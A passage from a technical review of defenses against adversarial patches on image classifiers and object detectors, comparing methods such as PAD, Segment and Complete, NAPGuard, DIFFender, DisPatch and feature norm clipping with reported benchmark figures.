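The published formula for the first heat map is puzzling, because unrelated regions should have low mutual information, yet PAD treats high values as suspicious. The small windows may explain why this works. If two unrelated 16-pixel windows each contain 16 different values, every pair of values occurs once, and the estimated mutual information is 4 bits, the maximum possible. Two windows of plain blue sky give 0 bits. The map may therefore partly measure disorder, as Jedi does, in which case it could miss a patch with few shades.

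The second sign depends heavily on how the patch enters the image. A digitally pasted patch has its own compression history, but a camera records and compresses a printed patch together with the scene. In a digital test with one printable patch, recompression alone gave an AP of 86.3, and mutual information alone gave 78.6. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality may be weaker for printed patches and that mutual information then matters more.

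On APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches that make detectors report absent objects, PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27%. In Zheng and colleagues' own printed tests of hiding attacks, however, PAD detected and removed the patches but also tended to mask people, which hides them from the detector just as a successful attack would. Many defenses that PAD had beaten in digital tests did better in these printed ones.

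### Are patches recognizable by high frequencies?

Fine detail and sharp edges in an image produce high frequencies, while gentle shading consists mostly of low ones. *NAPGuard* (2024) states that the features that make a patch effective lie mainly in the high frequencies. A common explanation for why naturalistic patches are hard to find is that their fine detail resembles the surrounding scene. A 2026 defense also uses frequencies, combining spectral decomposition with training the detector.

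Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation with two naturalistic patches, both pictures of dogs. GNAP uses the method from *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, which searches a generative network's possible outputs for an image that fools the detector. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model in a similar way. They compared these with three patches that did not have to look natural: T-SEA, TC-EGA, and AdvPatch, which follows Thys and colleagues. Histograms of the strength of the patches' frequency components showed little difference between the two groups at high frequencies.

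Zheng and colleagues then computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a recognition network extracts from them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zheng and colleagues report that, for patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary types were 57 to 75 apart, while the naturalistic patches were 149 to 173 away from them. They conclude that naturalistic patches are difficult because their data distribution differs from the one learned by defenses trained on ordinary patches.

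AP against each type of patch was also reported for six defenses: PAD; Segment and Complete, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard, which are trained to find patches; and DIFFender and NutNet, which use generative models. The defenses raised AP by 11 to 43 points against ordinary patches, but changed it by −6 to +10 points against GNAP and by 0 to +13 points against DM-NAP.

These raw gains exaggerate the difference because the naturalistic patches lowered AP less to begin with. AP averaged 92.7 on clean images, so a perfect defense could have gained only about 19 points against GNAP and 21 against DM-NAP. The table shows the share of the lost AP that each defense restored, calculated from the published averages.

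| Defense | Three ordinary patches | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 22–31% | 0% | 1% |
| Adversarial YOLO | 35–41% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 49–76% | 40% | 13% |
| DIFFender | 20–32% | −31% | 4% |
| NutNet | 56–74% | 37% | 47% |
| PAD | 59–66% | 50% | 62% |

Even after this adjustment, the three defenses trained to find patches did much worse against naturalistic patches, while PAD did only slightly worse. This fits the explanation based on data distribution. TC-EGA, an exception among the patches made against YOLOv2, fits it too. It was far from the other ordinary patches and evaded NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO effectively.

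When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on a more varied collection that included DM-NAP patches, its average precision against DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7. This shows that a network can learn to recognise these patches, but not that it will recognise a new kind of naturalistic patch.

The comparison gives defenders good reason not to rely on the amount of fine detail to identify a patch, but it is weaker evidence about which frequencies make the patch work. A histogram measures how much fine detail a patch contains, not whether that detail fools the detector. Filtering out a patch's high frequencies and retrying the attack would test NAPGuard's claim more directly. The comparison also used only one patch per attack and detector.

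### Inspecting the masks

A defense can improve the final score without finding the patch. Jing and colleagues found that Jedi lowered the attack success rate on APRICOT without locating the patches. They attributed the drop to image resizing in Jedi's autoencoder. A defender therefore needs to check the masks as well as the detector's output.

Clean images from the intended site are a good first test. Masks on foliage, lettering or patterned clothes suggest that the defense is reacting to ordinary texture. With digital watermarking, a mask over the main object suggests that the defense has flagged normal evidence as an attack. For person detection, the images should include people at several distances, since PAD's errors on people would not appear in pictures of empty streets.

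The defender can then photograph printed patches, including smooth patches, naturalistic patches and patches with few colours. If the mask is empty or covers only the patch's border, the patch probably lacks the chosen signature. Lowering the threshold may expose the patch but may also mask more of the ordinary scene, so the defender should rerun the clean images at the new setting.

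## Training a network to find patches

A defender can train a network to find patches using many images in which patches are marked, instead of choosing a signature by hand. The network usually runs before the protected model, and the defense covers whatever the network marks. How well this works depends on the training examples, because the network may learn something that all patches share or only what the patches in its examples look like.

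### Marking patches pixel by pixel

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a segmentation network, which gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. The method works as follows:

1. Attack an object detector to produce 55,000 training images, each with a 100×100-pixel patch, and train the network to mark the patch pixels.
2. Attack the segmentation network itself. Optimize patches that make it mark the wrong pixels, and train it further on these and on clean images.
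3. In use, mark every pixel whose probability exceeds 0.5.
4. Complete the marked area to a full square and black it out.

The second step needs neither the object detector nor hand-drawn labels, because the trainer already knows where each patch is.

The fourth step compares the network's mask M̂ with every possible square of side s. It covers each square whose mask M meets this condition:

d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ

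Here d is the number of pixels at which the two masks differ, and γ is the tolerance. If the network's mask is close enough to the real patch, the patch is one of these squares and the defense covers it completely. Suppose γ is 0.2, and the network misses 1,500 of a patch's 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 300 others. The masks differ at 1,800 pixels, a ratio of 0.18, so the defense covers the whole patch. A square shifted by one pixel differs from the real patch at 200 pixels, and therefore from the network's mask at no more than 2,000. It also qualifies, so the final mask extends slightly beyond the patch. If the network marks nothing, the ratio is 1 and the guarantee does not apply.

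When the patch size is unknown, the defense tries several sizes and raises γ gradually until some square qualifies or γ reaches its maximum. It also keeps the pixels the network marked, in case the patch is not square.

On 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, patches of 100×100 pixels lowered Faster R-CNN's mean AP from 49.0 to 14.4. Segment and Complete raised it to 45.0, or 44.0 against adaptive patches, without reducing the score on clean images. In the adaptive test, the first round of training alone gave a mean AP of 18.7. Training the network against attacks on itself raised this to 40.5, and completing the shape added the remaining 3.5 points. On aerial images, completing the shape contributed more, raising mean AP from 15.4 to 22.1.

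*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also marks individual pixels, then enlarges the mask slightly and fills it with the average colour. It trains its patch finder in two stages, starting with patches optimized only against the protected model. Once the finder starts to recognise these, training switches to adaptive patches, which are optimized against the finder and the model together and generated anew at every training step. Starting with adaptive patches would work poorly, because an untrained finder gives random gradients that mislead the attack.

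The adaptive attack also has to work around the finder's yes-or-no decision about each pixel, which has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues replace this decision with a smooth curve when they compute gradients, but keep it when they run the defense.

On ImageNet photographs with patches covering 2% of the area, one attack lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 14.4%. PatchZero restored it to 75.6%, but only to 55.5% when the attack was adaptive. On aerial photographs, the patch-finding network marked 99.8% of patch pixels under an ordinary attack and 98.8% under an adaptive one, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Small gaps in the mask may greatly affect accuracy. Xu and colleagues observed that uncovered pixels, especially at the border, can affect the result.

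Good results against a designer's own adaptive attack do not settle the matter. Zheng and colleagues later found Segment and Complete easy to bypass.

### Treating a patch as an object

An object detector can learn to detect patches just as it detects people or cars. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) adds "patch" to the classes of YOLOv2, so a single run finds both people and patches and takes almost no extra time. Its training alternates between optimizing patches against the current model and retraining the model on them. Under white-box attack, AP for people was 80.31, compared with 33.93 for ordinary YOLOv2. Mean AP on a standard set of clean images fell by 0.70 points. Unlike the segmentation networks, this defense requires retraining the detector itself.

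NAPGuard is a separate detector designed to distinguish a patch's aggressive features, which cause the error, from the natural features that disguise it. Its training adds a loss equal to the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for a normal image and those for a counterpart called an aligned image. This loss is meant to make the network respond to the aggressive features. Once trained, the network suppresses natural features when it runs. The paper reports that average precision for finding naturalistic patches improved by 60.24% on average over earlier methods.

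Locating patches accurately does not guarantee a good defense. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other defense, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

### Using few patch examples or none

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) introduced NutNet, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on clean images, so it tends to rebuild ordinary content well and unfamiliar patterns badly. NutNet treats a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image as a sign of a patch. The paper covers hiding and appearing attacks, with digital and physical tests on six detectors.

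NutNet does not learn from known attacks, which should help it handle new ones. Its weakness is that it may also have trouble rebuilding unusual clean content and may easily rebuild a sufficiently natural patch. In the earlier comparison, NutNet still restored far more of the AP lost to naturalistic patches than Segment and Complete did.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, insert patches of their own. A canary is a small picture, such as a zebra, optimized so that the detector finds it in a clean image but misses it near an adversarial patch. A woodpecker is a pattern optimized to make a hidden object detectable again. Both rely on the fact that a hiding attack usually lowers a person's score below the reporting threshold without removing every trace. The defense uses them as follows:

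1. Run the detector and collect boxes for people whose scores are too low to report but still above a second threshold, 0.05 for YOLO detectors. If there are none, treat the image as clean.
2. Paste a canary in or near each box and run the detector again. Raise an alarm if any canary is missing.
3. If all the canaries are found, paste woodpeckers into the original image instead. Raise an alarm if a new person appears.

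The canary's loss function is

L = λ·L_clean − L_patched

L_clean and L_patched are low when the detector finds the canary in clean and patched images, respectively. Minimizing L produces a canary that the detector finds in clean images but misses in patched ones. Feng and colleagues set λ to 2 to keep the canary from becoming so fragile that it caused false alarms.

These defensive patches require only 16 to 120 patched images from one known attack. Used together, they raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean images and took about a tenth of a second per image. They raise an alarm but do not correct the detector's output. The defense also needs to vary them, because adaptive patches evaded one fixed canary in 338 of 488 images, but in none when the defense randomly chose one of three animals and one of two positions for the canary.

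*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a newer defense that finds patches without training a network on them. APEX also starts from low-scoring boxes, but it crops the image to them so that a small patch takes up more of the area under analysis. In each crop, it combines two heat maps. One measures mutual information between neighbouring windows after blurring, much as PAD does, and the other measures abrupt changes in the strength and direction of edges. Segment Anything then supplies precise outlines, and an inpainting model fills the marked regions.

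APEX located 62% to 71% of naturalistic patches, depending on the attack, while Segment and Complete located 1% to 10%, where locating a patch required an IoU above 0.5. APEX's main drawback is that it takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues chose four of its settings by comparing 625 combinations, so it may need further tuning at a new site.

### How well trained networks handle new patches

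Feng and colleagues retrained Segment and Complete on the attacks they had used for their own defensive patches, then tested both defenses on those attacks and on others. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Segment and Complete scored 0.828 on known attacks and 0.037 on unknown ones. Its false alarms were rare, so an F1 of 0.037 means it caught only about 2% of unknown attacks. The defensive patches, canary and woodpecker, together scored 0.961 on known attacks and 0.947 on unknown ones.

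Zheng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would solve this problem. They built a collection of 94 patch types using 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, and used it to retrain three defenses. They then measured AP for people under seven attacks, two of which they had left out of training. The table gives AP before and after retraining, with results averaged across the five attacks used in training.

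| Defense | Five attacks in training | AdvCloak, left out | AdvTshirt, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

Retraining raised AP by an average of 15.09 points across all defenses and attacks. AP rose by 28.7 points on the attacks left out of training, compared with 9.6 on the others, because the defenses had started much lower on the left-out attacks. One result, Segment and Complete against AdvCloak, accounts for 3.2 of the 15.09 points.

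The experiment is good evidence that training on varied patches helps with unfamiliar ones, but the benefit is hard to predict. After retraining, Adversarial YOLO did about as well as Segment and Complete on the included attacks, but its AP against AdvCloak was 49 points lower, possibly because it has to learn people and patches in the same network. The experiment did not test this explanation. Two left-out attacks are also too few to show how a defense will handle others.

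Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, ran a simpler test with ten patches. They used existing vision networks to extract features from each image, then trained small classifiers to decide whether it contained a patch. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination of network and classifier was correct about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

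The 99% result on familiar patches came from using features from VGG16, a convolutional network, with an AdaBoost classifier. Features from a vision transformer with a simple linear classifier worked better on new patches, so a defender who compares designs only on familiar patches may choose the wrong one. The transformer design's accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

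### Assembling the training patches

A large training set can still lack variety. Segment and Complete originally trained its network on 55,000 images, with a separate patch optimized for each, but the patches were all the same size and came from one attack method against one detector. It is better to collect patches from many attack methods and target detectors, including naturalistic and irregularly shaped ones.

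Weak attacks are also worth including in training. Xu and colleagues trained a separate version of PatchZero on each of three kinds of patches and tested every version on all three. The subtlest kind did the least damage to an undefended classifier, but training on it worked best, giving accuracy between 77% and 81% on all three kinds. Versions trained on the two more conspicuous kinds reached 80% to 81% on those kinds but only 67% and 72% on the subtlest.

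The training set should also contain photographs of printed patches. In Feng and colleagues' tests of one known attack on YOLOv2, the retrained Segment and Complete scored 0.952 on pasted patches and 0.000 on printed ones. Wang and colleagues found that Segment and Complete did not reduce a printed patch's success rate on any of five detectors. The defense did better when Liu and colleagues trained it on photographs of 54 printed patches and tested it on six others. Successful attacks fell from 11 to 3 out of 138 photographs (7.97% to 2.17%), though these are small numbers.

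Testing a patch detector on familiar scenes can hide overfitting, just as testing it on familiar patches can. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard against one type of attack on five image collections. Its average precision for finding the patches was 99.46 on INRIA, the pedestrian photographs it was trained on, and between 42.92 and 58.15 on the other four. NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, which the paper attributes to small objects in high-resolution images. Training images should therefore match the resolution and viewing distances of the intended site.

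To check for overfitting, the defender should keep some attack methods, locations and printed patches out of training entirely. Splitting the images at random is not enough, because the same patch can then appear in both training and testing. A low false-alarm rate does not rule out overfitting, since a network that recognises only its training patches will rarely mark anything else. Segment and Complete had the fewest false alarms of the defenses Feng and colleagues compared, at 0.4% of clean images, but it missed nearly every unknown attack.

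## Filling in the patch: blanking, inpainting and diffusion models

Once a defense has marked a suspicious region, it has to replace it with something. The simplest fill is a single colour, usually black, grey or the average colour of the image. Inpainting instead estimates the missing content from the surrounding pixels. Jedi uses a classical form, which works inward from the edge of the mask and sets each pixel to a weighted sum of known pixels nearby. This can continue a wall or a sky, but it cannot produce a missing eye. Generative inpainting can, because its network has learned from many photographs what usually appears in such places.

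Zheng and colleagues tested black, grey and inpainted fills with nine defenses for person detectors. Black worked better than grey, while the results for inpainting varied by defense. They plotted the scores without listing them, but describe the overall effect of the fill as small and conclude that simple fills such as black are generally effective. Their main comparison is consistent with this. Averaged over eleven detectors, PAD, which uses black, reached an AP of 76.1 and NutNet, which uses grey, reached 76.5, while DIFFender, which repaints the region with a generative model, reached 56.2. The gap reflects mask quality as well as the fill, and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete.

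### Jujutsu

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) was an early use of generative inpainting against patches. Like SentiNet, it starts from a saliency map. It draws a box around the most influential region, covering about 20% of the image, and pastes the contents into two clean images where they hide as little as possible. If both images then receive the same label as the original, it masks the box in the original and fills it using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

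Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. When Jujutsu inpainted the box instead of blanking it, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 48.1% to 64.6% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Accuracy on CelebA was still modest because the GAN has to reproduce a particular person's features.

Inpainting did worse than blanking when the mask left much of the patch visible. When only a quarter of the box's pixels were masked, accuracy on photographs of places was 63.4% with blanking and 16.6% with inpainting, because the GAN based its fill on the remaining patch pixels. A mask for inpainting should therefore extend slightly beyond the patch.

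Jujutsu also dismisses an alarm as false if the label stays the same after the image is restored. This check lowered the average false-alarm rate from 3.3% to 0.7%.

### How a diffusion model works

Most newer defenses of this kind use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Its training mixes random noise into photographs, in amounts ranging from barely visible to overwhelming, and the network learns to predict the noise. The noisy image is

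x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is the noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. Given a prediction of ε, the same equation yields an estimate of x₀. Suppose a is 0.25, a pixel's value is 0.8 and its noise is 0.4. The noisy value is 0.746, and a perfect prediction gives back 0.8, but a prediction of 0.3 gives 0.97. Because such errors make a single estimate rough, the model usually removes the noise over many small steps. To inpaint, it also receives the known pixels and generates content that fits them.

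DiffPure, a 2022 defense against faint perturbations, adds noise to the whole image and then removes it, so that the perturbation disappears with the noise. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested DiffPure on patches in *DIFFender*. The patch survived at noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5, where 1 is the maximum, while levels of 0.7 and 0.9 destroyed the structure of the scene.

### DIFFender

Kang and colleagues noticed that at a noise level of about 0.5, most of the picture came back nearly unchanged, but the patch region differed between one denoised version and the next. DIFFender uses this difference to find the patch:

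1. Add noise at level 0.5.
2. Estimate the clean image in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt, and subtract one estimate from the other.
3. Do this three times, average the differences and keep the pixels above a threshold.
4. Smooth the mask and enlarge it slightly.
5. If the mask indicates a patch, inpaint it with the same diffusion model and a second prompt, such as "clean".

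Finding the patch takes six one-step estimates, while the restoration runs through the full denoising sequence. Kang and colleagues also replaced the words in the prompts with numerical vectors, which they tuned on eight attacked images.

One test of DIFFender used 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. GDPA, an attack that optimizes both the pattern and its position, lowered accuracy to 64.8%, and DIFFender raised it to 75.0%. RHDE, which searches for the most harmful position for a realistic sticker, lowered accuracy to 39.8%, and DIFFender raised it to 53.5%. For the face recognition model FaceNet, DIFFender raised accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% against GDPA and from 42.8% to 60.7% against RHDE. With printed patches on ten kinds of object, accuracy was 29% to 42% without DIFFender and 74% to 81% with it, depending on angle and distance.

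### DiffPAD

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, destroy the patch's fine detail by shrinking the image before the diffusion model restores it. The method needs no text prompts and no further training of the model:

1. Shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height.
2. Enlarge it again with the diffusion model, running the network 20 times.
3. Compare the result with the original. The patch usually changes more than the rest of the scene.
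4. Set a threshold that rises in proportion to the average squared difference, and count the pixels above it to estimate the patch's area.
5. Slide a square of that area across the difference map and choose the position that contains the most strongly changed pixels.
6. Mask the square and inpaint it with the same model, running the network another 20 times.

For example, if step 4 finds an area of 3,277 pixels in a 256×256 image, the square is about 57 pixels wide. In the shrunken image, the patch would have been only 14 pixels wide.

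Fu and colleagues justify the fourth step with a proof that the largest possible restoration error grows linearly with the patch's area. The actual error could grow differently, so they also checked the relation on sets of 25 attacked images and found it roughly linear.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the toaster-sticker method of Brown and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the classifier ConvNeXt from 83.9% to 4.7%, and DiffPAD restored it to 82.3%. Against LaVAN, DiffPAD restored accuracy from 3.9% to 82.2%. Jedi reached 80.3% and 80.8% in the same tests, so DiffPAD's advantage was small. DiffPAD assumes a single square can enclose the patch, an assumption that may fail for adversarial eyeglasses.

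### DisPatch

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, designed a defense for object detectors that regenerates the whole image but uses only part of the result:

1. Resize the image to 512×512 pixels and divide it into a checkerboard of 32×32 cells.
2. Inpaint the white cells using the black ones as context, and separately inpaint the black cells using the white ones. Each pass takes five denoising steps.
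3. Combine the new cells into a complete regenerated image.
4. Measure how much each pixel changed, smooth these values, and split the pixels into a low-change and a high-change group with k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. Replace the high-change pixels with their regenerated versions and keep the original pixels everywhere else.

The clustering produces two groups even when there is no patch, so DisPatch also replaces some pixels in clean images. This did little harm in the tests on INRIA, where mean AP on clean images averaged 93.9 without the defense and 95.1 with it. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the diffusion model and the detectors both being trained on COCO. Detectors trained on other images may not see this benefit.

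DisPatch was tested against three hiding attacks on three detectors. Mean AP averaged 68.6 without a defense, 87.2 with PAD and 89.3 with DisPatch. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, DisPatch raised YOLOv3's mean AP from 49.8 to 90.3. In a physical test, a person was filmed wearing a 12-inch-wide print of that patch. The person counted as hidden if no accurate box had a confidence above 0.9. Without a defense, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting. With DisPatch, it did so in 17% to 26%.

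### When a realistic fill is worth the cost

The table compares each defense's accuracy with the region blanked and with it inpainted. The tests differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Defense | Test | Blank | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jujutsu | ImageNet | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Jujutsu | Places | 75.1% | 81.4% |
| Jujutsu | Celebrity faces | 48.1% | 64.6% |
| DIFFender | ImageNet, Inception-v3, GDPA | 69.5% | 75.0% |
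| DIFFender | ImageNet, Swin-S, GDPA | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| DiffPAD | ImageNet, ConvNeXt, LaVAN | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| DiffPAD | ImageNet, Swin-V2, LaVAN | 82.1% | 81.4% |

For ordinary objects, inpainting usually adds a few percentage points over blanking. A classifier can often recognise a dog or a chair without the covered part, and a detector can find a person from the head and legs. The gain is larger when the label depends on details that the mask hides, as with faces. Inpainting also limits the damage when a defense masks a region that contains no patch. On clean images, Inception-v3 reached 91.4% accuracy with DIFFender's restoration and 86.3% when the defense blanked the marked regions.

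A closer match to the original image does not guarantee much better classification. Fu and colleagues measured this match with PSNR, where a higher score means a closer match. Images with the toaster-type patch scored 21.3 decibels. Blacking out the patch with Segment and Complete lowered the score to 19.6 but raised accuracy from 4.7% to 79.8%. DiffPAD's images scored 26.4 decibels, but accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than with the black fill. DisPatch also gained nothing from finer detail, as its AP was about the same with 50 denoising steps as with five.

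A plain fill may not stop an appearing attack, because the detector can report the filled area itself as an object. Ma and colleagues observed this with PAD's black fill on APRICOT. When any object reported at the patch counted as a successful attack, PAD lowered the success rate against the SSD detector only from 31.5% to 30.1%, while DisPatch lowered it to 17.1%. Zheng and colleagues found no such problem in a test that counted only false detections of people, which suggests that detectors mistake black shapes for objects other than people. Inpainting may still be unnecessary, since NutNet reached 17.8% against SSD without it and, averaged over three detectors, nearly matched DisPatch (25.0% and 24.8%).

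A defender can therefore start with a black or grey fill and compare it with inpainting on images from the intended site. Inpainting takes considerably longer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image and NutNet took less than a tenth of a second.

### Painting over an object or rebuilding the patch

An inpainting model fills the masked area with plausible content, which may differ from what was there. If a mask covers a small road sign in front of a hedge, the model may continue the hedge across it. The image then looks clean, but the sign has disappeared, which is the goal of a hiding attack. Ma and colleagues saw this loss of content when they made DisPatch's checkerboard cells twice as wide. The regenerated image lost much of a person's head and feet, along with a snowboard, because some cells covered these parts completely. Cells half the default width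 gave the model too little context and lowered AP against the patch of Thys and colleagues from 90.3 to 74.7.

The risk grows when the images differ from the model's training images. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, applied DIFFender to infrared images of pedestrians. YOLOv3 detected the person in all 128 clean test images, but missed 42.2% after the original DIFFender processed them. Adapting the prompts and their training to infrared reduced this to 7.0%. Inpainting may also add objects. In Zheng and colleagues' test of an appearing attack, DIFFender raised SSD's AP for people who were not there from 3.0 to 12.6.

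A naturalistic patch creates the opposite problem, because the model may rebuild it. A picture of a dog resembles the model's training photographs, so it may change little during denoising and be left unmasked. If only half of the dog is masked, the model may use the visible half to redraw the rest. Consistent with this, DisPatch restored 93% to 98% of the AP lost to the patch of Thys and colleagues across the three detectors, but only 66% to 77% of the AP lost to a naturalistic patch (calculated from the published scores). Patterns resembling the patch sometimes remained visible in DisPatch's output, although Ma and colleagues report that they no longer fooled the detector.

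It is less clear why DIFFender lowered AP against the dog-like GNAP patch in Zheng and colleagues' tests. DIFFender's masks overlapped poorly with ordinary patches too, so the drop may come from inaccurate masks rather than from rebuilding the dog.

### When a sticker covers the digits

Suppose a speed-limit sign reads either 30 or 80, and a sticker covers the left half of the first digit. The right halves of a 3 and an 8 look nearly the same, so the visible pixels fit both signs. Suppose also that 70% of the signs matching these pixels on local roads read 30. The defense calculates its fill from the visible pixels alone, so it has no way to treat the two signs differently. The highest accuracy any combination of fill and classifier can reach is

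max over y of P(y | v)

where y is a possible label and v stands for the visible pixels. In this example, the maximum is 70%, which the system reaches by always answering 30.

A generative fill can do worse. Suppose 70% of the true signs show a 3 and 30% show an 8, and the model paints the two digits in the same proportions regardless of the true sign. The answer is then right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The painted digit is also sharp, so the classifier may report high confidence in a guess. Running the inpainting several times can expose the problem if the digits vary, but not if the model always paints a 3. Without other evidence, such as an earlier video frame or a map, the system has to treat the sign as unreadable.

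Masking tests by Saxena and colleagues showed that such losses are common on traffic signs. Larger patches hide more information on ordinary objects as well. DIFFender's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.3% with patches covering 5% of the image to 56.6% at 15%, although less accurate masks may explain part of the drop.

### Purifying the whole image or only the suspected region

A defense that purifies the whole image does not have to find the patch, so a missed location or an unexpected shape matters less. It can also remove faint perturbations spread across the picture. Against PGD, a standard attack that adds such perturbations, Fu and colleagues measured 64.6% accuracy with DiffPure and 2.8% with Segment and Complete.

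DiffPure removes useful detail from the whole image. On ConvNeXt, it lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for DiffPAD. It raised accuracy against the toaster-type patch from 4.7% to 74.3%, but JPEG compression did slightly better, and attacks that take either method into account largely defeat it. When Fu and colleagues removed the patch-finding step from DiffPAD and used the restored image directly, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.7%.

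Restoring only the suspected region leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it is the better choice when the masks are reliable. If a mask misses part of the patch, the patch pixels left behind can still affect the model. DisPatch combines the two approaches by regenerating the whole image and keeping the new pixels only where the image changed most. Measured by average squared difference, it altered the harmless parts of the image about a third as much as PAD but about twice as much as NutNet.

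## Suppressing the patch's effect inside the network

Another group of defenses uses the features that the patch produces inside the network, either limiting them directly or tracing them back to the patch. Most of these defenses do not require retraining the network.

### How a few large activations decide the label

A convolutional network's final feature map holds a vector at each position, a list of numbers describing what the network detected there. Many classifiers average these vectors over all positions (global average pooling) and compute the class scores from the result. *DoPa* (2019) found that an adversarial pattern can cause abnormal activations that overwhelm the rest.

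In this invented example, each position in a 3×3 map holds two numbers, one for the evidence for "dog" and one for the evidence for "toaster". The patch affects only the centre position.

```
dog            toaster
1  1  1        0   0   0
1  0  1        0  12   0
1  1  1        0   0   0
```

The average is 8/9 = 0.89 for dog and 12/9 = 1.33 for toaster, so the classifier outputs "toaster", although eight of the nine positions are evidence for "dog". Suppose a defense limits every norm to the map's average norm, which is (8 + 12)/9 = 2.22. The eight dog vectors stay the same, while the centre falls from 12 to 2.22. The average for toaster drops to 0.25, and the classifier outputs "dog".

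The patch wins once the value at the centre exceeds 8 without clipping, or 64 with it. It can still win with clipping because larger values also raise the limit. Clipping helps less when the patch reaches more positions. If three of the nine vectors favour the toaster with a value of 12, the limit rises to 4.67, and the toaster still wins by 1.56 to 0.67.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, estimated how large the activations must be. Their approximate condition for a successful attack is

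√2 · Σ‖f*‖ > Σ‖f̃‖

where f̃ is the clean vector at one position, f* is the change the patch causes there, and both sums run over all positions. The factor √2 assumes that the change points in a very favourable direction for the attacker. Because a patch's influence is concentrated around its own position, a few vectors have to supply most of the left-hand side. For ResNet-50 and patches covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues calculated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean norm. This held for 99.2% of the test images.

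### Clipping feature norms

Yu and colleagues turned this observation into a defense called Feature Norm Clipping. It replaces each vector f with

g = (f / ‖f‖) · min(‖f‖, α·N)

where N is the average norm in the map and α is usually between 1.0 and 1.1. The vector keeps its direction and loses only its excess length. The patch's relative effect grew from layer to layer, so they clip after every block of the network instead of only at the end. Clipping adds no trainable weights and about 5% more computation in ResNet-50. The defender only has to run the training data through the network again to update its normalization statistics.

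Yu and colleagues optimized patches against the clipped network. On ImageNet, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 59.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.3%. Local Gradient Smoothing reached only 1.0% under attack from patches optimized against that defense. Clipping lowered clean accuracy more on the smaller MobileNet-V2, from 71.6% to 65.5%.

Clipping still leaves some errors. One misclassified image showed chocolate sauce, whose faint texture probably produced features too weak to outweigh even a clipped patch. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4% with a patch four times as wide as it was high, and to 50.6% when the attacker optimized a separate patch for each image. The earlier Faster R-CNN result, in which a patch 1.5 times as wide removed the defense's advantage, also fits the example above. Yu and colleagues returned to the approach in *Improving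 Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025).

### Using large activations to find the patch

Clipping treats every image the same way. Z-Mask, by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, changes the image only if it finds an abnormal region:

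1. Measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel on 500 clean images.
2. For a new image, convert each feature value h into a z-score, (h − μ)/σ. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, a value of 2.1 has a z-score of 8.
3. Average the z-scores over large windows, then over smaller ones, and multiply the results. This keeps connected regions of high values and removes isolated peaks.
4. Combine the maps from early layers into one heat map and those from deeper layers into another. The early layers give sharp outlines but also react to harmless objects, while the deeper layers distinguish patches better but locate them only roughly.
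5. Use the deep map to select regions of the early map. If the activation there exceeds a threshold, black out those pixels in the image.

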